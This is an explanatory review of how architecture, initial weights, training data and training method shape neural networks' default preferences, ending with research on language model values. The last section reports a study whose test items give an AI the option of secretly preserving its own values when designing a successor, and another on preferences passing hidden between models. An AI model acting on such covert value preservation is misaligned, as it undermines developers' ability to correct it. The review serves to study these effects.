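Colour and shape differ in so many ways that a preference for one is hard to explain. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, built sets of two-class problems that differ in only one respect. Each picture is

x = εyv + w

where y is the class, +1 or −1, v is a fixed pattern such as stripes of a certain width, ε is its strength, and w is random noise that leaves the pattern v untouched. One class contains the pattern and the other its negative. A new dataset uses a different v but has the same strength, the same amount of noise and the same number of examples.

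A picture of D pixels is a point in D-dimensional space, and v is a direction in that space. Changing v only rotates the dataset, so a learner without preferred directions would do equally well for every v. Each dataset has one useful pattern, so each rule is still learned separately, but here the rules are equally hard by construction.

Several well-known convolutional networks fitted almost all 10,000 training pictures for every pattern, but their accuracy on new pictures varied greatly from pattern to pattern. DenseNet did well on only a few patterns and memorised noise for the rest, while logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, did better. Removing the pooling layers made accuracy much more even across patterns.

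A two-pixel example shows how pooling creates a preferred direction. Suppose one class has the values (1, 1) and the other (−1, −1). Averaging the two pixels gives 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so the average still distinguishes them. If the classes are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the average is 0 for both and no longer distinguishes them. Earlier convolutional layers can prevent this by transforming the pattern before pooling, but the network first has to learn that transformation.

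The group found that they could work out an architecture's preferred directions before any training. They took many random settings of the weights and calculated the gradient ∇f(x), which records how much the output f changes with each pixel of the input x. The average

G = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ]

is a table that shows the directions in which untrained networks of this design respond most strongly. Its principal directions, ranked from strongest to weakest, are the neural anisotropy directions. When the group used these directions as the patterns v, accuracy fell steadily down the ranking.

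They also gave every training picture in CIFAR-10 a faint pattern that revealed its label, so a ResNet-18 could learn to use either the objects or the pattern. When the pattern lay along a highly ranked direction, the network did badly on unaltered test photographs, which shows that it had relied on the pattern. When an equally strong pattern lay along one of the lowest-ranked directions, the network learned the objects almost as well as usual. The architecture's preferred directions therefore affected which of two valid cues the network used.

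Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, asked how the training data change these directions. They find that, early in training, G changes roughly in proportion to

GSG

where S is the covariance of the training data, without subtracting the average. They prove this for a simple linear convolutional network with pooling, and their experiments support it for a ResNet, a vision transformer and LeNet, an early convolutional network.

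Suppose an untrained network has a response G of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the data vary four times as much in the second. The response then changes by 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 in the first direction and 0.1 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.04 in the second. The change is 25 times as large in the first direction, even though the data favour the second, because data and architecture interact. In an ordinary fully connected network, G is about the same in all directions, so the relative size of the changes depends only on the data.

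The same study found that networks do not always prefer simple features. Its training pictures contained a linear feature and a circular one, in which one class lay on a smaller circle than the other. When the linear feature lay along a strong direction of the architecture, the networks relied on it, as Shah and colleagues' networks did. As the researchers moved the linear feature to weaker directions, the convolutional networks and the transformer relied more on the circular feature, even though it is more complex.

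### Word order or sentence structure

The best-known equal-evidence test for language comes from a debate about how children learn grammar. English speakers turn "the newts do see my yak" into a question by moving "do" to the front. A learner could infer a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, or a sentence-structure rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", the word-order rule gives "don't the newts who fly do see my yak?", while the sentence-structure rule gives "do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" Chomsky argued that children rarely hear examples that distinguish the two rules, yet all learn the sentence-structure rule, so they must have an inborn bias towards sentence structure.

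McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave networks the same problem. The networks learned to copy a sentence or turn it into a question, depending on the marker at its end. Their training included copying sentences like the one about newts that don't fly, but every question in training fitted both rules.

The study compared three kinds of recurrent unit, the component that updates a network's memory after each word. The simple recurrent network (SRN) is the oldest, and the GRU and LSTM add gates that control what the memory keeps. The study also varied attention, which gives the network access to the whole input while it produces the output. Location-based attention selects positions in the input without using the words there, while content-based attention uses those words. The table shows how often the question began with the auxiliary that the sentence-structure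 rule predicts. Each figure is the median of 100 networks with different seeds.

| Unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed the basic task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Content-based attention produced more structural answers than location-based attention in the SRN but far fewer in the GRU, so the effect of the attention type depends on the network. GRUs and LSTMs scored differently partly because a GRU, unlike an LSTM, keeps its memory values between −1 and 1. Adding such a limit to the LSTM with location-based attention raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that unlimited values make it easier to count words, which favours a rule based on word order.

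The results also depended on chance. Individual SRNs with content-based attention differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the examples, yet they ranged from 17% to 90%. Someone who trained only one network could have reported either preference.

A network could score well on questions because of something particular to that task, so McCoy and colleagues added a second task, in which the network changes a verb's tense and must make the verb agree with either its subject or the most recent noun. Only networks built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence chose the structural rule in both tasks. The trees gave those networks extra information, but sequential networks did not generalise by structure even when their input marked it explicitly, so the design itself made a difference. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*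 (2025) extends the test to German questions and to a task that moves an object into the subject's position.

### How pretraining changes the choice

All these networks started from random weights. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) reports that pretraining gives other sequence-to-sequence networks a bias towards sentence structure. This agrees with Warstadt and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa came to prefer grammatical rules only after a great deal of pretraining.

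*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, October 2026) tested how earlier training affects whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. Sentences such as "dogs on the donkey play" distinguish the two rules, because the subject, "dogs", is plural and the nearest noun, "donkey", is singular. The group first trained small GPT-2 models on text in one language, either with or without sentences that distinguish the rules. They then froze the transformer layers and continued training on English text from which they had removed such sentences.

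Distinguishing sentences in the first stage raised accuracy on a test of verb agreement, where guessing gives 50%, from 56.0% to 61.5% when that stage was in English and from 52.8% to 54.5% when it was in German. The gains from Russian and Japanese were about one point or less. On a second, smaller test, the German distinguishing sentences lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, so the effect across languages is weak at best.

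The benefit also depended on shared vocabulary. It failed to carry over when both stages used the same English text but the second gave every word piece a new number. The models therefore seem to have learned something tied to particular word pieces more than a general preference for sentence structure. They were small and were trained on only 50 million tokens per stage, so larger models might transfer more.

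The English text may not have been perfectly balanced either. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed every sentence with a noun between subject and verb, along with deeply nested sentences, but they note that related constructions remain in the text. These could provide indirect evidence for one rule, as they could when a construction is deleted for altered-data retraining.

### When equal evidence is not equally visible

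Two cues can predict the label equally well but differ in size, contrast or noise. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a cue's predictivity, or how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it.

"On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning" built inputs by multiplying two hidden features by separate constants and adding the results. Multiplying a feature makes it larger but no more informative. When each feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. With a large enough difference in size, they did so even when the larger feature was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it.

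Their theory predicts, under some approximations, that a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. Here a is the size of the feature, and μ is the distance of each class's average from the boundary between the classes, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose feature 1 has a = 2 and μ = 1, so it gives the right label 84% of the time. Feature 2 has a = 1 and μ = 1.5, so it gives the right label 93% of the time. The products aμ are 2 and 1.5, so the network relies more on feature 1, although feature 2 is right more often. If the two features were equally predictive, the network would always rely more on the larger one.

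The group found the same thing with images when it trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class. The network favoured whichever object covered more pixels. When one object covered four times the area of the other, the network could favour the larger object even if that object's colour indicated the class less reliably.

Several experiments with competing cues are harder to interpret because one cue is larger than the other. In the coloured rectangles of Jarvers and Neumann, colour fills the whole object, while only the outline shows its orientation. The objects of Scimeca and colleagues have the same imbalance. A preference for colour in these pictures doesn't mean that a network would favour colour whatever its strength. The preference again comes from an interaction between data and architecture, since the pictures make one cue larger and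 the nonlinear network favours the larger cue.

One remedy is to make the cues identical except for the property under study, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did with patterns of equal strength. Colour and shape have no common scale, so an experimenter can vary their strength instead. The colours could become gradually paler, with a new network trained at each level, until a network follows colour and shape equally often. If one architecture reaches that point at 40% of full colour and another at 10%, with the same pictures and training, the second has the stronger preference for colour. The architectures can be compared this way even though neither figure establishes how much colour would be "equal" to shape.

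## Varying architecture, initial weights and training data together

Most of the experiments so far changed one suspected cause and kept everything else fixed. Such an experiment can show that a cause matters in one setting, but not whether it would matter as much in another. A factorial design can show both, because the experimenter trains networks with every combination of the suspected causes, such as all four pairings of two architectures and two datasets.

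Suppose the score is the share of ambiguous pictures that a network classifies by texture. In this invented example, the effects of data and architecture simply add up:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Architecture B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Effect of the architecture | 0.10 | 0.10 | |

Changing the dataset shifts the score by 0.40 with either architecture, and changing the architecture shifts it by 0.10 with either dataset. The data have four times the effect of the architecture here, but that ratio depends on which datasets and architectures are compared. More similar datasets would shift the score less.

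In another invented example, architecture B scores 0.40 whatever its data:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Architecture B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Effect of the architecture | 0.40 | 0 | |

The high score needs both architecture A and dataset 1, so the two causes interact and have no separate shares. The size of the interaction is

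interaction = (A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂)

where A₁ is the score of architecture A on dataset 1, and so on. It is 0 in the first example and 0.40 in the second. Averages would hide this. In the second example, the average effect is 0.20 for the data and 0.20 for the architecture, although no single change in the table shifts the score by 0.20.

A factorial design can also reveal causes that changing one thing at a time would miss. Suppose every combination scores 0.80 except architecture B on dataset 2, which scores 0.40. An experimenter who starts with architecture A on dataset 1 and changes only the data, then only the architecture, sees no effect either time. Testing architecture B on dataset 2 shows that either architecture A or dataset 1 was enough to produce the preference.

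Two architectures, two datasets and two kinds of initial weights make eight combinations. Networks of different shapes can't start from the same weights, so the experimenter has to vary the source of the weights, such as a random draw or particular earlier training.

### Comparing effects with the spread across seeds

Networks that differ only in their seed also get different scores, so each combination needs several runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of s across seeds, and each of the four combinations has n runs, the standard errors are

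average effect of one factor: s/√n

interaction: 2s/√n

With s = 0.10 and five seeds per combination, the standard error is 0.045 for an average effect and 0.089 for the interaction. In the first example, the data effect of 0.40 is about nine standard errors from zero, but the architecture effect of 0.10 is only about two. With one run per combination, the standard error of the architecture effect would be 0.10, as large as the effect itself. Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many runs.

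*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that changing the random seed can move benchmark accuracy by 2–4% in language models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. A 2% gain seen with a new architecture can therefore be due to chance. The variation stayed large when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

A single seed often sets both the initial weights and the order of the data, so separating their effects requires a seed for each. Seeds don't always do what their labels suggest, so they are worth checking. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had to train replacement models for *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* after discovering that a public set of models meant to differ in their initial weights had not used different seeds for those weights.

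They needed these models, which are versions of Pythia with 160 million weights, to find out what two language models must have in common for a preference to pass from one to the other. They fine-tuned a teacher model to favour a particular animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The student could pick up the preference even though the animal never appeared in the numbers. In the table, a run counts as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

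| What teacher and student shared in pretraining | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Data order and initial weights interacted strongly. Sharing the data order raised the success rate by 50 points when the models also shared initial weights, but lowered it by 3 points when they didn't. Neither shared property was necessary for transfer, which happened more often than chance would explain even in the last row.

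The interaction also depended on the training method. When students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, pairs that shared everything had no consistent advantage.

### Four architectures with practised initial weights

Initial weights can also carry information from earlier tasks. Bencomo and colleagues tested how much this information changes the differences between four architectures: a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer. They trained 430 models by meta-learning, which uses many small tasks to find initial weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly.

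For each practice task, the network takes one training step,

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the initial weights, L for the loss on a few examples of the task, and α for the step sizes, one for each weight. The network with weights θ′ then answers further questions from the same task. An outer training loop adjusts θ and α to reduce the errors on those questions, averaged over many tasks.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, and each task is to estimate a hidden number from one noisy measurement y. The training step moves the weight from θ to (1 − α)θ + αy. If the hidden numbers average 4 and vary as much as the noise does, the best values are θ = 4 and α = 0.5. A measurement of 6 then gives an estimate of 5, halfway between the measurement and the average hidden number in earlier tasks.

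These values improve estimates on similar tasks but worsen them on very different ones. For example, if both the hidden number and the measurement are 20, the model's estimate is only 12. A model that started at 0 with a step size of 1 would have reached 20.

In one experiment, the networks learned concepts such as "red and small" from labelled pictures of objects that varied in colour, shape, size and pattern. The table shows their accuracy after ten pictures.

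| Architecture | Random weights, 200 training steps | Meta-learned weights, one training step |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.775 | 0.935 |
| Convolutional network | 0.842 | 0.937 |
| LSTM | 0.818 | 0.946 |
| Transformer | 0.807 | 0.943 |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst architecture shrank from 0.067 with random initial weights to 0.011 with meta-learned ones. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because accuracy can't rise above 1. Comparing error rates partly corrects for this limit, and by that measure the gap shrank less. The worst architecture made 1.42 times as many errors as the best with random weights, and 1.20 times as many with meta-learned weights.

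The convolutional network's advantage on this task is more accurately credited to the combination of convolution and random weights than to convolution alone, since the other three architectures did about as well once all four had prior training. Someone who tested only the randomly initialised networks might miss this. The same caution applies to default preferences, although Bencomo and colleagues measured accuracy, not a choice between cues.

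The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of initial weights, because meta-learning also tuned the step sizes. The meta-learned weights contain information from thousands of practice tasks, so their advantage ultimately comes from data.

The benefit disappeared on tasks far from those the networks had practised. In another experiment, they learned to give the remainder when a number below 100 is divided by a fixed divisor. After practising with divisors from 1 to 20, every architecture had an average squared error below 0.3 on those divisors and above 50 on divisors from 21 to 40. The gap remained even when the examples covered all 100 numbers with little noise. The same architectures did better with random initial weights and a single training step. As in the one-weight model, the initial weights biased the answer towards earlier tasks. An LSTM, for instance, produced curves like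 those of the divisors it had practised.

Architecture still mattered for recognising handwritten characters from five examples each. Practice on 30 alphabets raised the transformer's accuracy from 11.9% to 89.6% and the convolutional network's from 73.6% to 94.9%, while the LSTM reached only 26.0%. When the practice set contained only ancient alphabets, accuracy was 5 points lower for the convolutional network and 34 points lower for the transformer. The convolutional network's design seems to compensate for practice that doesn't represent the test well.

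### Initial weights crossed with training text

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with every combination of two kinds of initial weights, four mixtures of pretraining text and three model sizes. Half the models started pretraining from random weights, and the others started from weights that had first been trained for 500 steps to predict sequences of matching brackets.

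The brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in nine of the twelve combinations of training text and model size. The gain depended on the text. In models with 3 billion weights, it was 1.9 points on a mixture called Marin, 1.8 on SmolLM3 and 0.0 on OLMo3. Another 500 steps of training on ordinary text had little effect, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

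The group altered the Marin mixture to find which property of the text mattered. Raising its share of mathematics from 1.3% to 17% left the gain at 2.0 points, while removing all web text cut it to 0.2. The missing gain on OLMo3 remains unexplained, because the version of Marin with more mathematics had the same share of web text as OLMo3 and still showed a gain.

Most combinations had only one run. Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable if it is larger than its standard deviation across checkpoints of a run. A stable gain lasted through part of that run, but another seed might not reproduce it. They repeated the comparison with three seeds only for the 3-billion-weight models on Marin, so chance could explain some of the difference between mixtures.

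The experiment also tested what the initial weights contributed. The earlier training seems to help by giving the model practice in retrieving earlier items. The ability to repeat a list from earlier in the text improved in all twelve combinations, seven of them stably, while accuracy on a grammar test improved stably in only one. Sequences from a cellular automaton, which have no nested structure, helped about as much as brackets. Previous researchers thought that training on brackets gave a model a bias towards grammatical structure, but the effect of retrieval practice is easy to mistake for such a bias.

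### A fair comparison of architectures

Swapping architectures can also change a model's size, memory and best learning rate. A later part of Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models*, dated December 2025, addresses these problems while testing Canon layers, small components that mix a token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it. The study covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. It measures ability rather than default preferences, but the same controls would suit either.

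Each model with Canon layers was trained on the same batches of text, in the same order, as its counterpart without them. This matters because the choice of text can have a larger effect than the architecture. In earlier runs by Nvidia, models of the same size differed by about 7 points on an average of ten benchmarks, depending on which of three datasets they were trained on. Canon layers raised that average by about 1 point in models with 8 billion weights.

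Every model was also trained at two or three learning rates that had done best in a wider search. The tuned 8-billion-weight model scored about 62.6 without Canon layers and 63.6 with them. An Nvidia model trained on the same data for the same number of tokens scored 60.1. Using it as the baseline would have made the gain from Canon layers look like 3.5 points instead of about 1.

Tuning the learning rate separately for each architecture makes it harder to find the source of a preference, because the rate may affect the preference directly. Hermann and colleagues, for example, found more shape bias at higher learning rates. A difference between two tuned models could therefore come from either the architecture or the rate. Training both architectures at the same set of rates helps separate these explanations. In all four settings of model size and training length, Allen-Zhu's worst run with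 Canon layers beat the best run without them.

Allen-Zhu tested the models before any post-training. Otherwise, a difference could have come from the post-training data or objective.

Training one model with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens took about 40,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100,000, so the study varied the learning rate instead of repeating seeds. Transformers with Canon layers did better than those without them in all eight comparisons at the same size, training length and learning rate. If the layers made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 256 (2⁸). But the runs used a fixed seed, so the comparisons were not fully independent. The transformers with Canon layers also used a reduced form of positional encoding, so the gain can only be attributed to the two changes together.

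Two parts of an architecture can also interact. The models GLA5 and GDN2 both compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, and GDN2 uses a more elaborate rule to update it. The table shows their average benchmark scores at 1.3 billion weights.

| | Without added Canon layers | With added Canon layers |
|---|---|---|
| GLA5 | 56.9 | 59.7 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 | 59.4 |

GDN2 leads by 1.1 points without Canon layers and trails by 0.3 with them. At 8 billion weights, adding Canon layers shrinks its lead from 0.4 to 0.2. Allen-Zhu suggests that GDN2's elaborate rule mainly helps to mix neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do directly. Someone who compared the models only without Canon layers would have credited the rule with more than this mixing.

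Most of these differences did not show up in the earlier experiments with 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu argues that when two architectures score about the same, the right conclusion is often that "this experiment cannot tell them apart". A study of default preferences should likewise report how large a difference it could have missed. If the estimated effect of architecture is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.12.

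### Crossing finished language models

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large language model again, but they can fine-tune each of several existing models on each of several datasets. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* calls this cross-tuning. It uses two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, which contain requests with suitable answers. Fine-tuning each model on each dataset with three seeds produced twelve models.

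They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases by comparing answers to two versions of a question. To test for anchoring, they asked what share of a resource to allocate, either directly or after first asking whether the share should be more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answers shifted in the direction typical of people.

The table gives the average scores for two of the biases. Belief bias here means judging valid arguments by how believable they are, and the endowment effect means overvaluing something because one owns it.

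| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

For belief bias, changing the pretrained model shifts the score by about 0.3, while changing the instruction data shifts it by no more than 0.03. The researchers chose this bias because the original fine-tuned versions of OLMo and T5 scored in opposite directions, so a difference between the models was to be expected. Swapping the instruction data did not reverse that difference, which is the informative result.

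The endowment effect looks more like an interaction, since the instruction data shift OLMo's score by 0.40 and T5's by 0.12 in the opposite direction. The interaction is the difference between the two shifts, 0.52, with a standard error of about 0.29 calculated from the spread across seeds. This is weak evidence, given that there were 32 biases to choose from.

A single training run could be very misleading. The three copies of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. Their average is −0.23 with a standard error of 0.25, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

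To compare overall patterns, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. They divided the points into two groups, either by pretrained model or by instruction data, and calculated a silhouette score. For one model, this is

(b − a)/max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The average over all the models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap completely.

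Grouping by pretrained model gave a separation score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Only the first result was statistically significant. The separation was modest, since models built on different pretrained models were on average only about 12% further apart than models built on the same one. Using the answers to individual scenarios instead of one score per bias made both groupings significant, though pretraining remained the stronger influence.

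This traces much of the difference to pretraining, but not specifically to the pretraining text. OLMo and T5 differ in text, architecture, size and objective (OLMo learned to predict the next token, and T5 to fill in missing pieces), and any of these could have produced the different biases. The relative strength of pretraining also depends on which models and datasets are compared. Two very different pretrained models will tend to make pretraining look important, just as two very different datasets would make the data look important in the first invented table.

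The fine-tuning method could also have exaggerated the influence of pretraining. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices might help preserve earlier preferences.

A check on six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral addresses some of these concerns. All six were fully fine-tuned, without LoRA, on either Tulu-2 or another instruction dataset, ShareGPT. Grouping them by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, while grouping them by instruction dataset gave 0.014. The pattern can therefore appear without LoRA and between pretrained models that are more alike than OLMo and T5, since Llama 2 and Mistral are both decoders with about 7 billion weights. This makes the difference between encoders and decoders a less likely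 explanation, but Llama 2 and Mistral still differ in both their pretraining text and details of their design.

The check also uses only six models. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, so the division by pretrained model would come out best by chance 10% of the time, and even a perfect result couldn't reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

Separating the effect of the pretraining text from that of the architecture would require pretrained models that differ in only one of them. Some small ones already exist. Tang and colleagues used OLMo models with 1 billion weights that share an architecture but vary separately in initial weights and pretraining text. Fine-tuning these on one instruction dataset, with several seeds each, would show whether changing the pretraining text is enough to change a bias. The same experiment could test a more specific change, such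 as adding text about AI, although models this small may not show every bias found in larger ones.

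## Applying the tests to a language model's values

One way to find out where a language model's values come from is to add text about AI to its pretraining data, which researchers have done with models of almost 7 billion weights. A value here is a stable preference among outcomes or actions that a model shows across many prompts. Support for immigration, for example, would count as a value if the model expressed it consistently across fifty differently worded questions rather than in a single answer.

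### Measuring a value

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They sampled five answers to each question and had another model, GPT-4o, estimate the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. A model's value on topic T is then

v(T) = (average p_support, average p_neutral, average p_oppose)

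where each average covers all the questions and answers on that topic.

The averages can hide instability. A model that supports immigration on 25 questions and opposes it on the other 25 scores (0.5, 0, 0.5), and so does a model that supports or opposes it at random on every question. The first model reacts to the wording and the second has no preference, so neither has a value in the sense used here. Also reporting the spread across questions would reveal both problems.

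A language model's values are harder to measure than edge preferences. An experimenter can tilt a grating by one degree without changing anything else, but changing the wording of a moral question may change its meaning. The order of the options also affects the answer, so *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user, measures moral verdicts separately for each order and averages them. It also includes a version in which the user adds an irrelevant remark, to separate the effect of social pressure from the effect of an extra sentence.

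A language model can also respond without giving a judgment. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to complete sentences with a moral judgment, but 94 of 300 completions commented on the question without taking a side. The researchers then allowed only two answers, which produces a verdict but may overstate how firm the preference is.

Changing the role in the prompt could also bring out different values, because a model told that it is an AI assistant may answer by predicting what such an assistant would do.

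### Changing the text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues used altered-data retraining to test whether text about badly behaved AI makes a model more likely to choose bad behaviour. They trained four versions of a transformer with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text. For two of the versions, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the training text.

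They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly preserve its own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from AI safety articles and textbooks. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned option when told in the prompt that it was an AI assistant.

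| Text about AI in training | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The group generated about 2,800 of the added documents from each article question, so the fall from 45% to 9% is partly due to training on similar scenarios. The textbook questions had no matching documents, which makes the fall from 40% to 6% more informative. However, the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the versions could have learned to recognise a particular style of aligned answer.

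The best-controlled comparison is between the two versions with added documents, because both received roughly the same amount of extra text about AI in high-stakes situations. They differ by 42 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions. Extra text about AI can't explain these differences by itself, so the behaviour described in the documents must matter.

The evidence that text about bad AI creates a preference for bad behaviour is weaker. Random guessing would give 50%, and so would always choosing the first option, because the group presented the options in both orders. The 51% in the third row could therefore mean that the model had no preference. On the textbook questions, the added documents made no difference. Removing text about AI lowered the scores, but the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, including material about other hostile non-human characters,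 and the group replaced that text with repeats of other documents.

All four versions then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary version chose the misaligned option on 34% of the article questions, and the version with documents about aligned AI did so on 9%. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25.

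The version trained with documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, though simple inheritance from the data would have made it more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. The safety examples were a small part of the post-training data and mostly concerned misuse, such as dangerous requests, rather than deception or power-seeking by AI. More targeted examples might have narrowed the remaining gap further.

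When the model was tested before post-training, adding the documents only in an extra stage that made up the last 1% of training had a larger effect than spreading them throughout. After post-training, the two approaches gave similar results for documents about aligned AI, with 15.2% misaligned answers when the documents were added late and 13.2% when they were spread throughout.

Tice and colleagues did not vary the architecture, model size or optimiser, and they trained each version once. Their error bars show variation across eight prompt formats, not across seeds. Seed variation is unlikely to explain a 36-point difference, but it could explain the rise from 45% to 51%. The experiment is strong evidence that data can control these choices in one architecture, but it does not show what the same documents would do in another.

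### Models trained only on old text

Training only on text from before a certain year changes the data much more. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained Talkie, a 13-billion-weight model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie with GPT-5.5 on twelve contested moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job when her husband can support the household. The models took opposite sides on ten of them. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the training text, because GPT-5.5 also differs from Talkie in size and post-training.

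It is also unclear whether Talkie expresses the opinions of its period. Its answers matched majority opinion in old Gallup polls on five of eight questions. Coin tosses would do at least that well 36% of the time, and the polls date from after 1931.

The modern twin would make a much better comparison. Its base version is available for this purpose on talkie-lm, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but Levine and colleagues report no measurements of either model's values. Base versions are preferable because Talkie's post-training used modern Claude models to judge its answers and hold conversations with it. Even the base versions differ in more than the period of their text. Old books and newspapers contain scanning errors and cover different subjects, and some later text slipped through the filter, so Talkie can provide a little information about the Second World War.

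Comparing models trained on text up to different cutoff dates would show whether values change gradually with the text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on old Polish text, lists several projects with such models, including Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-weight models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If their answers to a moral question shifted steadily with the cutoff, the shift would be hard to attribute to the architecture. Measurements so far have focused on things other than values. For example, in *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested their model's language ability and its knowledge of 2,344 historical events.

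### How values change during post-training

Bhatia and colleagues tracked values through post-training in two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The examples came from either WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers.

They also estimated the stances in the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The models shifted toward the more common stance in their fine-tuning data. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama's answers by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. The pattern was similar in both model families, so the fine-tuning data largely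 determined the direction of the change. However, Llama and Qwen are both transformer decoders, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of architecture.

The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With two standard datasets, Bhatia and colleagues report little or no change in values, although in their figures one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the two answers in a pair usually take the same stance and differ in style.

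To test this explanation, they built a set of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, the smaller Llama's support on immigration changed by different amounts depending on the training method:

| Method | Change in support |
|---|---|
| DPO, which compares the model's preferences with those of the fine-tuned model | +0.53 |
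| SimPO, which stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a set margin | +0.15 |
| PPO, which penalises departures from the fine-tuned model | 0.00 |

The data and architecture were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the training method, including its objective. Weakening PPO's penalty allowed larger changes. When the group reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because the fine-tuned model already favoured support.

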